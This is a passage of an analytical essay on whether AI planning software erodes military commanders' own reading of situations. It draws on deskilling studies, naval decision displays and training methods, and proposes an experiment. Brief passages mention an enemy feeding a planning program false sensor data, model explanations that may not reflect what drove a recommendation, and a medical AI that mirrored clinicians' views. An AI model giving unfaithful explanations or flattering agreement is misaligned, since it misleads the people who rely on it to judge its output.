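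The pilots also worked alone, although airliners normally have two pilots. A commander usually has a staff, and a staff officer may notice what the commander misses, as when someone objected to the wood in the brigade planning exercise. This protection is weaker if the whole staff looks at the same proposed plan.

Doctors are a weaker substitute for commanders. Those in the trial had about ten minutes for each written case, and nothing in the case changed while they were thinking. A diagnosis is also a judgment about what is going on, so the trial is better evidence of how software might affect a commander's reading of a situation than of how it might affect the choice of an action.

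Neither the pilots nor the doctors faced an opponent. The errors in these experiments were accidental, and a pilot who knew enough about Texas thunderstorms could have caught them. An enemy who learns what a planning program tends to suggest could prepare for those plans. The enemy could also feed the program's sensors false information that makes a bad plan look good, and the commander would then have to catch errors designed to be missed.

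## What happens to judgment if the commander only checks the machine's option?

A commander who only checks a machine's plan can still find faults in it, but he is less likely to notice that it was made for a different situation. How much this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well he would have done alone. Nobody knows whether years of checking would weaken his own ability to recognize situations. The closest evidence, from doctors, is mixed.

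### What the plan leaves out

A commander who starts from a proposed plan may lack the expectancies that recognition would have given him, so after he gives the order he may be slower to notice that the plan isn't working. If the commander at the plastics factory had copied his hose positions from a screen, his crews would have stood in the same places, but he might not have known how soon the smoke should change and could have waited much longer before suspecting a mistake.

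An officer can also check that a plan is plausible without recognising the situation. There may be enough fuel, the timing may work and the units may be in range, but the plan may still solve the wrong problem. At the laundry-chute fire, checking the plan to send hoses upstairs would not have revealed that the flames were already there. The captain misread that fire himself, so recognition can also fail, but he had an expectancy that his crews' report could contradict.

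A checker may also miss a better option. Athens retells a story from William Slim's memoir of the retreat from Burma. One of Slim's brigades had stopped at a bridge because its tanks weighed thirteen tons and the bridge's maximum load was six. Slim asked who had built the bridge and learned that it was a well-known British engineering firm. In his experience such firms allowed a safety margin of 100%, so he ordered the tanks across, and they made it. A planning program with the six-ton limit in its data would have routed the brigade another way, and an officer checking that route would have found nothing wrong with it.

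The story is less reassuring than it sounds, because a 100% margin on six tons allows twelve tons, not thirteen. Generals are also more likely to publish the hunches that worked than the ones that failed.

### The case for checking

Commanders with staffs have always worked from other people's plans. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so software used in the earlier steps shapes the result before anyone approves it. The article presents this as a warning about AI, but it applies equally to a staff. If a commander exercises judgment when he picks one of three staff plans, it is not obvious why he would stop doing so when a program writes them.

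The commander can also still use mental simulation. Athens lists four uses for it: finding weaknesses in an option, finding ways to fix them, discovering new opportunities and noticing things he had ignored. He can do all four with a plan he didn't think of. Simulation may even force him to size up the situation, because he can't imagine how the enemy will react without deciding what the enemy is trying to do.

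This is a good reply, but it assumes the commander simulates the plan properly. The British fire commanders rarely seemed to look ahead before acting, and the tank officers in training had trouble imagining an opponent's response. A polished plan on a screen gives an officer less reason to try to simulate what would happen.

The commander may also be tired or inexperienced. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that doctors become less vigilant when tired, interrupted or overloaded. Computers don't tire, though they can fail when the data they receive changes. An officer on his third night without sleep might do better with the machine's first option than with his own.

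Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied software that marks possible polyps (growths in the bowel) during camera examinations. With the software, less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Experienced doctors didn't improve. Junior officers may likewise have the most to gain from a machine's option, but they are also the least equipped to notice when it is wrong.

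Checking the machine's option could also leave commanders more time for judgment. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that with AI in the command system, commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. That would be a gain if commanders don't use the time to approve more plans.

### Is a machine like a staff?

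Officers can check a machine's draft well when they have made the plan themselves and the software only writes it up. In an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a plans officer stood between a map and a whiteboard and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The officers had already assessed the problem and chosen a plan, so they could recognise a mistake in the draft as a departure from what they meant.

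Checking a plan works less well when software generated it. If a staff officer wrote the plan, the commander can ask why the attack goes in from the north, and the officer can name the report he relied on and say what he assumed and what he left out.

Some software can answer questions too. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors. Palantir says users can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. However, the explanation a language model writes on request may not describe what produced the recommendation. Critics of Klein's interviews pointed out that people's accounts of their own reasoning can also be inaccurate, but a commander has had years of practice at telling when a subordinate is guessing.

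The commander also needs time to question the machine's option. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that AI in targeting reaches conclusions faster than anyone can question them. A commander doesn't have to approve a plan as fast as a program writes it, but if he spends an hour questioning a plan that took eight seconds to write, most of the advertised gain in speed disappears.

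Shared training may matter more than either of these. Most commanders once served on a staff and know the mistakes that tired captains make. They can also assume that an officer who handled the hard parts of a plan well got the easy parts right. That assumption is unsafe with software, which might coordinate thirty units perfectly but fail to account for cloud over the target.

A commander and staff who learned the same doctrine will tend to overlook the same things, so a machine that makes different mistakes is useful as a second opinion. But a machine that supplies the first option is harder to supervise than a staff, because the commander has less idea where to look for its mistakes.

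### How a better machine can lead to worse decisions

An illustrative calculation shows why the quality of the machine's options isn't enough to settle the matter. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose an officer's first option is bad 20% of the time, and he catches 70% of the bad ones before acting. The other 30% get through, so he acts on a bad option in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of decisions. Now suppose a machine's option is bad only 10% of the time, but he catches only 40% of the bad ones because he lacks the expectancies that would expose them. He then also acts on a bad option in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of decisions.

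Now suppose the situation is unfamiliar to both the officer and the machine. The officer's first option is bad 40% of the time and the machine's is bad 50% of the time, and he catches the same proportions of bad options as before.

| Situation | Whose option | Bad | Bad ones caught | Bad ones acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Officer's | 20% | 70% | 6% |
| Familiar | Machine's | 10% | 40% | 6% |
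| Unfamiliar | Officer's | 40% | 70% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar | Machine's | 50% | 40% | 30% |

A trial that used only familiar problems would show no difference between the two methods. Even if one problem in ten were unfamiliar, the overall rates would be 6.6% and 8.4%, a difference that a small trial could easily miss.

The example assumes that the officer never rejects a good option, that he replaces each bad one he catches with a good one without any loss, and that all bad options do equal harm. It also assumes that he catches his own mistakes more often than the machine's, which accounts for most of the gap in the unfamiliar case. If he caught 70% of both, the figures for that case would be 12% and 15%. This assumption could be wrong, since people often overlook flaws in their own ideas. None of the experiments on pilots or doctors measured how often the same people caught each kind of mistake.

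The officer probably wouldn't still catch 70% of his own bad options in an unfamiliar situation either, because his expectancies depend on recognizing the situation. If he caught only 40%, he would act on a bad option 24% of the time, not far below the machine's 30%.

A problem that is unfamiliar to people may still be familiar to the software. In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's. At those rates, an officer who approved all of the tool's plans unread would act on a bad one 3% of the time. If he worked alone and caught 70% of his own bad plans, he would act on a bad one about 16% of the time. Approving plans unread is dangerous when a situation falls outside what the designers foresaw and the officer's own experience would have been some help.

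### Does choosing among options build recognition?

Skilled recognition grows from practice with clear feedback, as Kahneman and Klein agreed. An officer who picks from a machine's list learns whether the plan worked, but if he never formed his own view of the situation, he has no view to check against the outcome.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems (2026)* raises a related worry that a machine might always take over the same narrow task first, so that people lose that skill while keeping others. Producing the first option is such a task. The paper offers no sure remedy, partly because a commander often has good reason to use the system that frees up most of his attention first.

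On the other hand, software might provide more practice. A battle manager who handles five or six taskings in an hour instead of one sees many more situations in a career. He could learn faster than his predecessors if he sizes up each situation before looking at the options. Otherwise, he will mostly learn which kinds of recommendation tend to work.

Experiments on learners suggest that people build more skill when they do the thinking themselves. In Wu, Belem and Fu's *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. The researchers varied the cost of asking, but participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

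Predictions based on how people performed with the AI also overestimated how well they would do without it. An army that assesses its officers only in exercises with the software running could make the same mistake.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had an assistant that would give the answer on request. After 15 problems, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that lost the assistant did worse and was less persistent. This is better evidence of cause, but the sudden removal may have unsettled people for a few minutes without reducing their skill.

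Other results vary. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* reviews several, including a study of school mathematics in which unrestricted AI harmed later performance but a tutoring version largely avoided the harm. Another study, from 2024, found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning. This evidence is more relevant to whether a lieutenant would acquire recognition than to whether a colonel would lose it.

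### Do experts lose skill they already have?

The best-known evidence on experts is a study of colonoscopy in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that introduced AI polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

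Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, when they examined patients without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors may have rushed when they worked without the software,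 which would lower the rate even if they had lost no skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* calls the finding a contested first signal and adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. But one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, went from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall of about 20% is proportionally almost the same as the main result and only narrowly missed statistical significance, which weakens the objection. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, didn't change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall.

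Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, with three doctors improving and three getting worse.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both use small groups of doctors, and their ranges of plausible effects overlap. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, and some doctors found its sound signal annoying, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

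The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That would be useful to a hospital giving up the software, but less helpful to a commander whose software fails in the middle of a battle. He is in the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI, and he can't wait a few months for his skill to recover.

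Training with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI detection later had better quality measures than those taught conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. Sánchez's review of the medical literature up to August 2026 cites the Polish result as its evidence of lost skill and classes it as a signal that needs more testing.

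Spotting a polyp is also a much narrower skill than reading a battle. The doctor looks for one kind of thing on a screen, and the software marks where it might be. A commander has to work out what is happening before he knows what to look for. He could therefore lose more by handing that task over, but he could also find it harder to hand over.

### What is missing for the military

No comparable study of commanders has been found. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has spent several years trying out generative AI in planning events and exercises, but that its effect on people's thinking remains unexplored. Defense One (2026) reports that commanders, including Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO, have begun to worry about this, and that the Pentagon shows little sign of taking precautions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets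 with civilians and found some evidence that the cadets judged AI advice more sensibly, but this does not show how either group would change over time.

A useful study would ask officers to size up a set of problems and write down their first option without software, then test them the same way after they had used the software for several months. It would also test a similar group of officers who hadn't used the software, and the graders wouldn't know which group an answer came from.

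Such a study would be harder to run than the one in Poland. Colonoscopists do hundreds of similar examinations a year and find an adenoma in about a quarter of them, so a hospital has a baseline. Armies have no such figure for their commanders and usually don't record an officer's first option in an exercise, so nobody has the measurements to show whether commanders' recognition is already getting worse.

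The effect may also start before officers join the military. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, worries that students who rely heavily on generative AI will join less able to challenge what it produces, though he says this needs more study.

### Clausewitz's coup d'œil

The most ambitious argument for loss comes from Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. *Coup d'œil*, French for a glance, was the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's rapid grasp of a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop this ability through practice and keep it through experience, and that AI wears it away in three ways:

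- **Automation bias:** commanders get into the habit of deferring to the machine.
- **Algorithmic monoculture:** everyone uses similar models, so fewer people notice what those models miss.
- **Delegated infopolitik:** designers build political and ethical choices into the software, where commanders can't see them.

Their starting point is reasonable. Athens had already argued that the recognition-primed model explains much of what military writers meant by *coup d'œil*. Those writers disagreed about where it comes from. T. E. Lawrence thought a general could sharpen his instinct by practising until it became a reflex, whereas Jomini, a Swiss theorist of Clausewitz's time, held that no book could teach the talent to someone who lacked it by nature. If Jomini was right, relying on software would erode less of a commander's judgment, but modern research on expertise supports the view that it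 comes from practice.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that deferring to a machine today leads to losing an ability over a career. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. The pilot experiments are too small and too varied to support such a general figure, and in both of them at least one participant chose the poor option without any suggestion. Even if the figure is right, it describes single decisions. A commander could defer too often and still be able to read a battle without the machine. The contested Polish study comes closest to showing that he couldn't.

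The point about monoculture is stronger because it holds even if no one loses skill. If ten brigade commanders start from the same model's suggestion, they may all make the same mistake, however good each would have been alone. Common doctrine already has some of this effect, as it did on the Swedish staffs who stuck too closely to their templates. But a commander can depart more easily from a template he knows by heart than from a pattern in the model's suggestions that he has never noticed.

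Most officers may not have much *coup d'œil* to lose. Athens noted that Slim and Adan had far more combat experience than the average American officer will ever get. For officers who have only been on exercises, the greater risk may be that they never develop *coup d'œil*, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat treat the problem as largely one of education.

They say the main issue isn't whether machines give better recommendations in particular cases. That is fair for an army thinking about the next twenty years. But a commander in battle can't ignore which plan is better, because turning down the better one to keep himself in practice puts his soldiers at greater risk.

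### When is approval the commander's own judgment?

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). It is difficult to say what else is needed.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* proposes that officers should be able to assess and compare AI-generated courses of action, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. Requiring time and awareness is sensible, but requiring comparison seems too strict. The fireground commanders made most of their decisions without comparing options, and few people would say they weren't using their own judgment.

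Requiring the commander to have thought of the plan also seems too strict. A commander who recognises the situation and sees that the machine's plan suits it is doing much the same as the AEGIS officers did with their planned responses.

A better standard is that the commander has read the situation for himself and would have rejected the plan if it hadn't fitted. Before giving the order, he should be able to say what he thinks is going on, what he expects to happen next and what would make him stop. If he can only repeat the reasons on the screen, he has approved the plan without judging it.

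Stanislav Petrov met this standard in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls that Petrov decided the alarm was false and didn't pass it on to his superiors. Petrov later said one reason was that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the computer showed. This expectancy didn't come from the machine, so he could use it to test the alarm.

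Many approvals of ordinary staff plans would also fail this test, for instance when a commander just picks the staff's favourite in a staged briefing. Replacing the staff with software may make such approvals more common if plans arrive faster than anyone can think about them.

A commander is responsible for his orders whether or not he thought about them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with two minutes to approve a plan he can't test is in that position, and his signature shows who is accountable but not whether anyone judged the plan.

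## Which aids and procedures keep the commander's own recognition at work?

The best evidence is for displays that help an officer read the situation. In a US Navy test, experienced teams using one picked out the important contacts sooner. Asking the commander for a short answer before the machine's option appears takes little effort and probably helps, as does using the machine as a critic, but nobody seems to have tested either on commanders. Training can bring officers' answers closer to those of a panel of experts, but that doesn't necessarily mean they perform better in the field.

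### Displays for reading the situation

A congressional investigation suggested that stress might have contributed to the 1988 Vincennes incident, and the Navy responded with its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. One part of the programme produced a display for the two officers who decide whether to fire, the ship's captain and the tactical action officer.

Morrison and colleagues worked from Klein's model and wanted to support decisions rather than automate them, so they mostly kept the ship's existing data and changed how officers saw it. On the older screens, an officer had to remember an aircraft's earlier height and compare it with the current one. The new display plotted the aircraft's height and distance over time and showed the range of both the aircraft's and the ship's weapons.

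Other panels dealt with different parts of the job:

- **Response manager:** a bar for each planned response, showing the earliest and latest moment at which it would work and whether the crew had already done it.
- **Basis for assessment:** the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, plus the assumptions that either reading requires. An officer who sees that "threat" assumes the aircraft is armed can send a friendly aircraft to look.
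- **Priority list:** the contacts in order of urgency, to help a stressed officer avoid fixing on one of them.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish status displays, which show what is known, from command displays, which tell the user what to do without giving the reason. They cite research in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. A user who receives a command has to infer the situation from it, much like a commander who starts from a machine's plan.

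The Navy's display both supported the commander's own recognition and replaced part of it. The response manager named the next planned action, and the software labelled each contact a threat or a non-threat. The officers who tried the display asked for a way to override its labels and priorities.

Eight experienced teams tested an early version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the display beside its usual screens and two with the usual screens alone, in a balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts in a short time. At set moments the researchers asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

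Teams using the display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, probably because the threats were obvious by then. Teams with the display were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They didn't warn more aircraft or point radar at more of them, so they don't seem to have become more aggressive, although some of the experts doubted that these actions were a good measure.

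The results on communication are less consistent. The abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the results section reports no difference in their overall rate. Only messages about certain subjects, such as an aircraft's speed or its electronic signals, were less frequent.

Morrison and colleagues couldn't test the panels separately, so nobody knows which ones helped. The designers meant one panel to support feature matching, the officers' most common strategy, by comparing each contact with the typical values for a threat. The officers disliked it, and the designers dropped it. Designers evidently can't predict which screen experts will use just from knowing how they think.

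A bigger gap is that the paper reports no trials in which the software's threat label was wrong, so it is unclear whether officers would have caught the mistake or been misled, as the pilots in 2024 were by the red highlights. The study also did not compare this software with software that proposed actions. It therefore supports only the half of the 1988 prediction that says aids to situation awareness will help.

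Klein described a similar success in his 1997 survey. His group and others redesigned the screen used by weapons directors on AWACS, the Air Force's radar aircraft. After 4.5 hours of practice with the new screen, the directors performed about 20% better than on their regular screen, which they had used for more than 1,000 hours. The figure comes from people who worked on the redesign, but the directors' much longer experience with the regular screen put the new one at a large disadvantage.

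A display of this kind adds almost no time to the decision itself, but it takes effort beforehand to work out what officers need to see and to train them to use it. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998), which returned to the eight-team study, says that significant work remained on both.

### The commander's answer first

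In an answer-first procedure, the commander says what is happening, what he intends to do, and what he expects to happen next before the machine's option appears. The captain at the laundry-chute fire could have said, "It's a shaft fire and it just started. I'll send hoses to the floors above. They'll get there before the flames."

The commander can use his own reading of the situation to notice if the machine's plan solves a different problem, and he can compare the plan with the action he intended. He can tell when to stop by checking events against what he expected. The expectation is most useful when it includes a deadline, as at the plastics factory.

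Suppose the statement takes 15 seconds to say and the software needs eight seconds to produce its options. The software can run while the commander is talking, so the added delay is seven seconds. Working out what to say may take much longer, but he has to size up the situation anyway to judge the options properly.

The evidence is indirect. Clinicians who answered before seeing an AI's opinion still benefited from it, and in simple laboratory tasks people relied less on bad recommendations when they had to decide first. Zhang and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the recommendation appears after a delay. They also point out that people get no help while they decide on their own, which makes the software less useful. This is a good reason to leave the situation display on throughout and hold back only the proposed action.

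Logging several hundred of these statements, each with its eventual outcome, would also give armies the baseline they lack for judging whether commanders' recognition is getting worse.

The most obvious of three serious objections is time. The lieutenant on the overpass went through four options in under a minute, and making him dictate each one would have been absurd. When a decision has to take seconds, the officer needs to have formed the answer beforehand, as the pilots did when they settled on Casablanca while the flight was still quiet. Naval planned responses work in much the same way.

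An officer who has committed himself to an answer may also become stubborn. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people formed a few explanations from early data and found it hard to add others, even when later data contradicted the first ones. They also cite a study that found several biases, including a preference for confirming evidence, in trained naval personnel doing their normal air-defence work. This finding counts against Klein's view that experienced people are free of such biases. Announcing an answer in front of the staff could easily make these tendencies worse.

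Stating an expectancy helps a little, because it commits the commander to a prediction that can turn out wrong. He could also write it down privately instead of announcing it. In a study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the bias towards confirming evidence. A determined officer can still explain away contrary evidence, such as smoke that stays black when he expected it to change.

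The last objection is that novices may have no useful first option. A lieutenant's first idea may come from last week's exercise, and asking him to say it aloud could commit him to a bad plan. In a real operation, it seems better to ask him only what he thinks is happening and what he expects next, then show him the machine's option. In training, he should also say what he would do, because he learns what he missed when his answer is bad.

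### The machine as critic

The software can also wait for the commander's plan and look for faults in it. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal called "evaluative AI", in which the software helps people test their own hypotheses instead of giving them an answer.

Klein's group had already developed a human version, the PreMortem. The planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why, so finding a weakness shows expertise rather than disloyalty. According to Klein, Army-supported research found that helicopter crews rehearsing a mission mostly ran through its steps in order and did little to anticipate trouble. A program could do the PreMortem in seconds. Given the brigade staff's plan to block the road in the wood, it might list as a weakness that forward observers couldn't direct artillery there.

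Two medical designs suggest how a critic could leave the recognising to the expert. One directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without revealing whether the model classified them as tumour. Its designers set it to flag generously, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly confident about the rest. The other, a proposed redesign of a tool for diagnosing sepsis, suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about a patient. A military version might circle a stretch of road and leave the officer to see that it is a good place for an ambush, or suggest where to send a drone.

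A critic that flags plans readily also raises more false alarms. Suppose 20 of a commander's 100 plans are bad, and the critic flags 80% of the bad plans and 30% of the good ones. It then gives 16 correct warnings and 24 false ones. If each warning takes a minute to consider, the commander spends 24 minutes reconsidering good plans for the chance to repair 16 bad ones. A planning staff should be glad to spend that time, but an officer with two minutes per decision may start dismissing the warnings unread.

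A software critic can also agree too readily, like the medical AI that tended to mirror the clinician's opinion. One safeguard would be for the software to assess the situation and store its assessment before it receives the commander's plan.

The Navy's basis-for-assessment panel, which showed the evidence for and against an assessment, is the closest thing to a test of an aid that challenges the commander's reading. Officers thought it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, but in practice they looked more often at the quick panels in the upper half of the screen. Such an aid may be used least when a wrong reading is most dangerous.

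In a related arrangement, the commander sets limits and the software searches within them. He might rule out the bridge and insist on keeping a company in reserve, which he can't do sensibly without some view of the battle. But the search result can look more trustworthy than it is. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who set limits and asked for a route took the poor eastern one almost as often as those who were shown it without asking. Commanders who use software this way would still need to say what should happen next on the route it returns.

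### Training people to have a first option

A tactical decision game gives the player a short description of a battlefield and a few minutes to write orders, which other players and experts then discuss. Officers practise coming up with an option, the step that planning software takes over. The Marine Corps has used pencil-and-paper versions under heavy time pressure, partly to teach officers to act without waiting for more information.

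Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, complain that the games often consist of experts debating the answers, which leaves beginners to guess at the general principle. They suggest starting with worked examples, then scoring orders against a checklist, such as whether the player used the available artillery. Players then compare their answers with experts', consider how changes to the scenario would affect the plan, and finally join the debate. This order is sensible, but they don't test it. They also note that such exercises may be better at finding agreement on what not to do, which would still be useful to someone whose job is to reject bad machine options.

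Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the ShadowBox method, which lets trainees compare their reading of a situation with experts' when no expert is present. A scenario stops at several decision points, where trainees rank a handful of options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed.

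Hintze gave 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants a series of scenarios and showed only some of the lieutenants the experts' answers. After one day, those who had seen the answers scored 86.9 on the last scenario, and the others scored 73.6. He didn't adjust for their starting scores.

Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, then tested the method without an instructor leading the discussion. About 60 Marines spent three hours on four scenarios. Those who saw the experts' answers matched the panel's top choice at 46% of decision points in their first scenario and 59% in their last. The Marines who got no feedback finished at 44%. Thirty Army lieutenants using tablets went from 48% to 58% in an average of 47 minutes, but they had no comparison group, and ten of them got worse.

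These scores are a rather narrow measure. The scenarios were about dealing with civilians without making enemies. The researchers started with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't fit the trust-building approach they wanted to teach, so a better score means answering more like the remaining three. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how the scores translate to performance on the job, and Klein's company sells the training.

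In ShadowBox, trainees commit to an answer before they see the better one, which is the right order for this purpose. But ShadowBox supplies the options, so trainees never have to think of one. Asking them for an action before showing the list would fix that but slow down scoring. Klein and Borders believe that a decision game with a skilled facilitator teaches more than ShadowBox does, but they have no data on this and have seen mediocre facilitators produce disappointing results.

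Officers also need practice with machine options that are wrong, and ordinary practice may not provide it. If 3% of a tool's plans are faulty, as with the best tool in DASH 3, an officer who reviews 20 plans has a 54% chance of seeing no faulty ones. If he sees none, he could reasonably conclude that checking wastes time.

Instructors can plant faults in the plans used in exercises. Some plans should contain contradictions that a careful reader can find, such as a route over a destroyed bridge, and others should be good plans for a different situation. Afterwards the instructor should show which cue revealed each fault. But if a third of the plans in an exercise are bad, officers may learn to distrust good plans in the field. Real faults may also not resemble the planted ones. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this method with commanders.

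Training could also make better use of the review after an exercise. Klein observed that these reviews concentrated on what officers did and neglected why they had gone wrong. If officers have recorded beforehand how they read the situation and what they expected to happen, the instructor can see whether an officer misread the situation or read it correctly and chose badly.

### Matching the remedy to the time and the person

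The revised Army staff manual that Klein welcomed in 1997 already fitted the procedure to the time available, with a separate process for quick decisions by a commander with one or two staff. The table extends this approach to options offered by a machine. Its columns refer to experience with the kind of situation at hand, because a veteran commander can still be new to pumping-station fires.

| Time to decide | Knows this kind of situation | New to this kind of situation |
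|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Situation display and planned responses, with no machine option unless he asks | Planned response or machine option, plus one sign that would mean stop |
| A few minutes | Short answer first, then the machine's option or criticism | Own reading and expectancy first, then the machine's option |
| Hours | Commander's own plan, which the machine criticises, and a separately prepared alternative | Own written reading first, then a comparison of several machine options |

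The Navy's test supports giving situation displays to experienced officers who are under time pressure. The case for the other aids and procedures is mostly inference. The hardest case is someone who has seconds to decide and no relevant experience. Formal comparison won't help him, because he has no time for it and, as Klein argues, novices tend to make mistakes in applying it. A machine's option may well be the best one available to him.

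A commander may not realise that the right-hand column applies to him. As a rough check, he can try to say what should happen next. If he can't, he probably hasn't recognised the situation, however confident he feels.

### An experiment that could detect replacement

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a larger test that the Navy planned. It would compare eight six-person teams on ordinary screens with eight that had the new display and training. Observers would ask during each scenario which threats were most serious, and a camera system would track where the tactical action officer looked. The main comparison changed the display and the training together, so it couldn't show which had caused any difference. The researchers had also struggled to get raters to agree.

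An experiment on machine-suggested options could use 60 officers, half of them experienced. Years of service alone wouldn't be enough to sort them, so each officer would first solve ten problems without software, and graders who didn't know his rank would score his first options. The researchers would also count the similar operations or exercises he had commanded.

Each officer would then work through 24 problems over two days, half familiar and half unfamiliar, under three conditions:

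| Condition | What the officer does | Problems | Faulty options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Studies the problem and decides | 8 | 2, which he never sees |
| Machine before | Sees its option as the problem opens, then decides | 8 | 2 |
| Machine after | States his reading, action and expectancy, sees its option, then decides | 8 | 2 |

The problems would rotate so that each appeared equally often in every condition. The hidden faulty options matter because some officers would choose the same bad plan unaided.

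In each condition, one faulty option would contradict something on the screen, and the other would be a sound plan for a different situation. An officer who only checks the plan should notice the contradiction but may not notice that the other plan doesn't fit the situation. Across the 60 officers, each kind of fault would appear equally often in familiar and unfamiliar problems.

In all three conditions, the screen would go blank after every decision, and the officer would list the cues that mattered, explain what was happening and predict what should come next. Researchers would wait until then because asking officers in the "before" condition for their own idea first would turn it into the "after" condition. Two graders who didn't know the condition would compare the cues with a list that experts had drawn up in advance, and would count an expectancy only if it was specific enough to be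 proved wrong. Eye tracking would show which information the officer had looked at. The simulation would then continue until an event contradicted the correct expectancy, and the researchers would time how long the officer took to react.

The results could separate the ways a machine might influence him:

| What happened | Cues and expectancies, compared with no machine | Faulty options chosen, compared with no machine |
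|---|---|---|
| The machine replaced his recognition | Fewer cues, vaguer expectancies | More, especially plans for the wrong situation |
| The machine pulled him off a sound reading | About the same | More |
| He used the machine's option as a check | About the same or better | No more, perhaps fewer |

With two faulty options per officer, there would be 120 chances to choose one in each condition. If officers chose 30% of them when the machine went first and 15% when it went second, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the decisions are independent. Within the experienced group alone, the chance would be about 50%. Testing whether experience protects officers from choosing faulty options would therefore take at least twice as many people, and it is hard to find experienced commanders who can spare two days.
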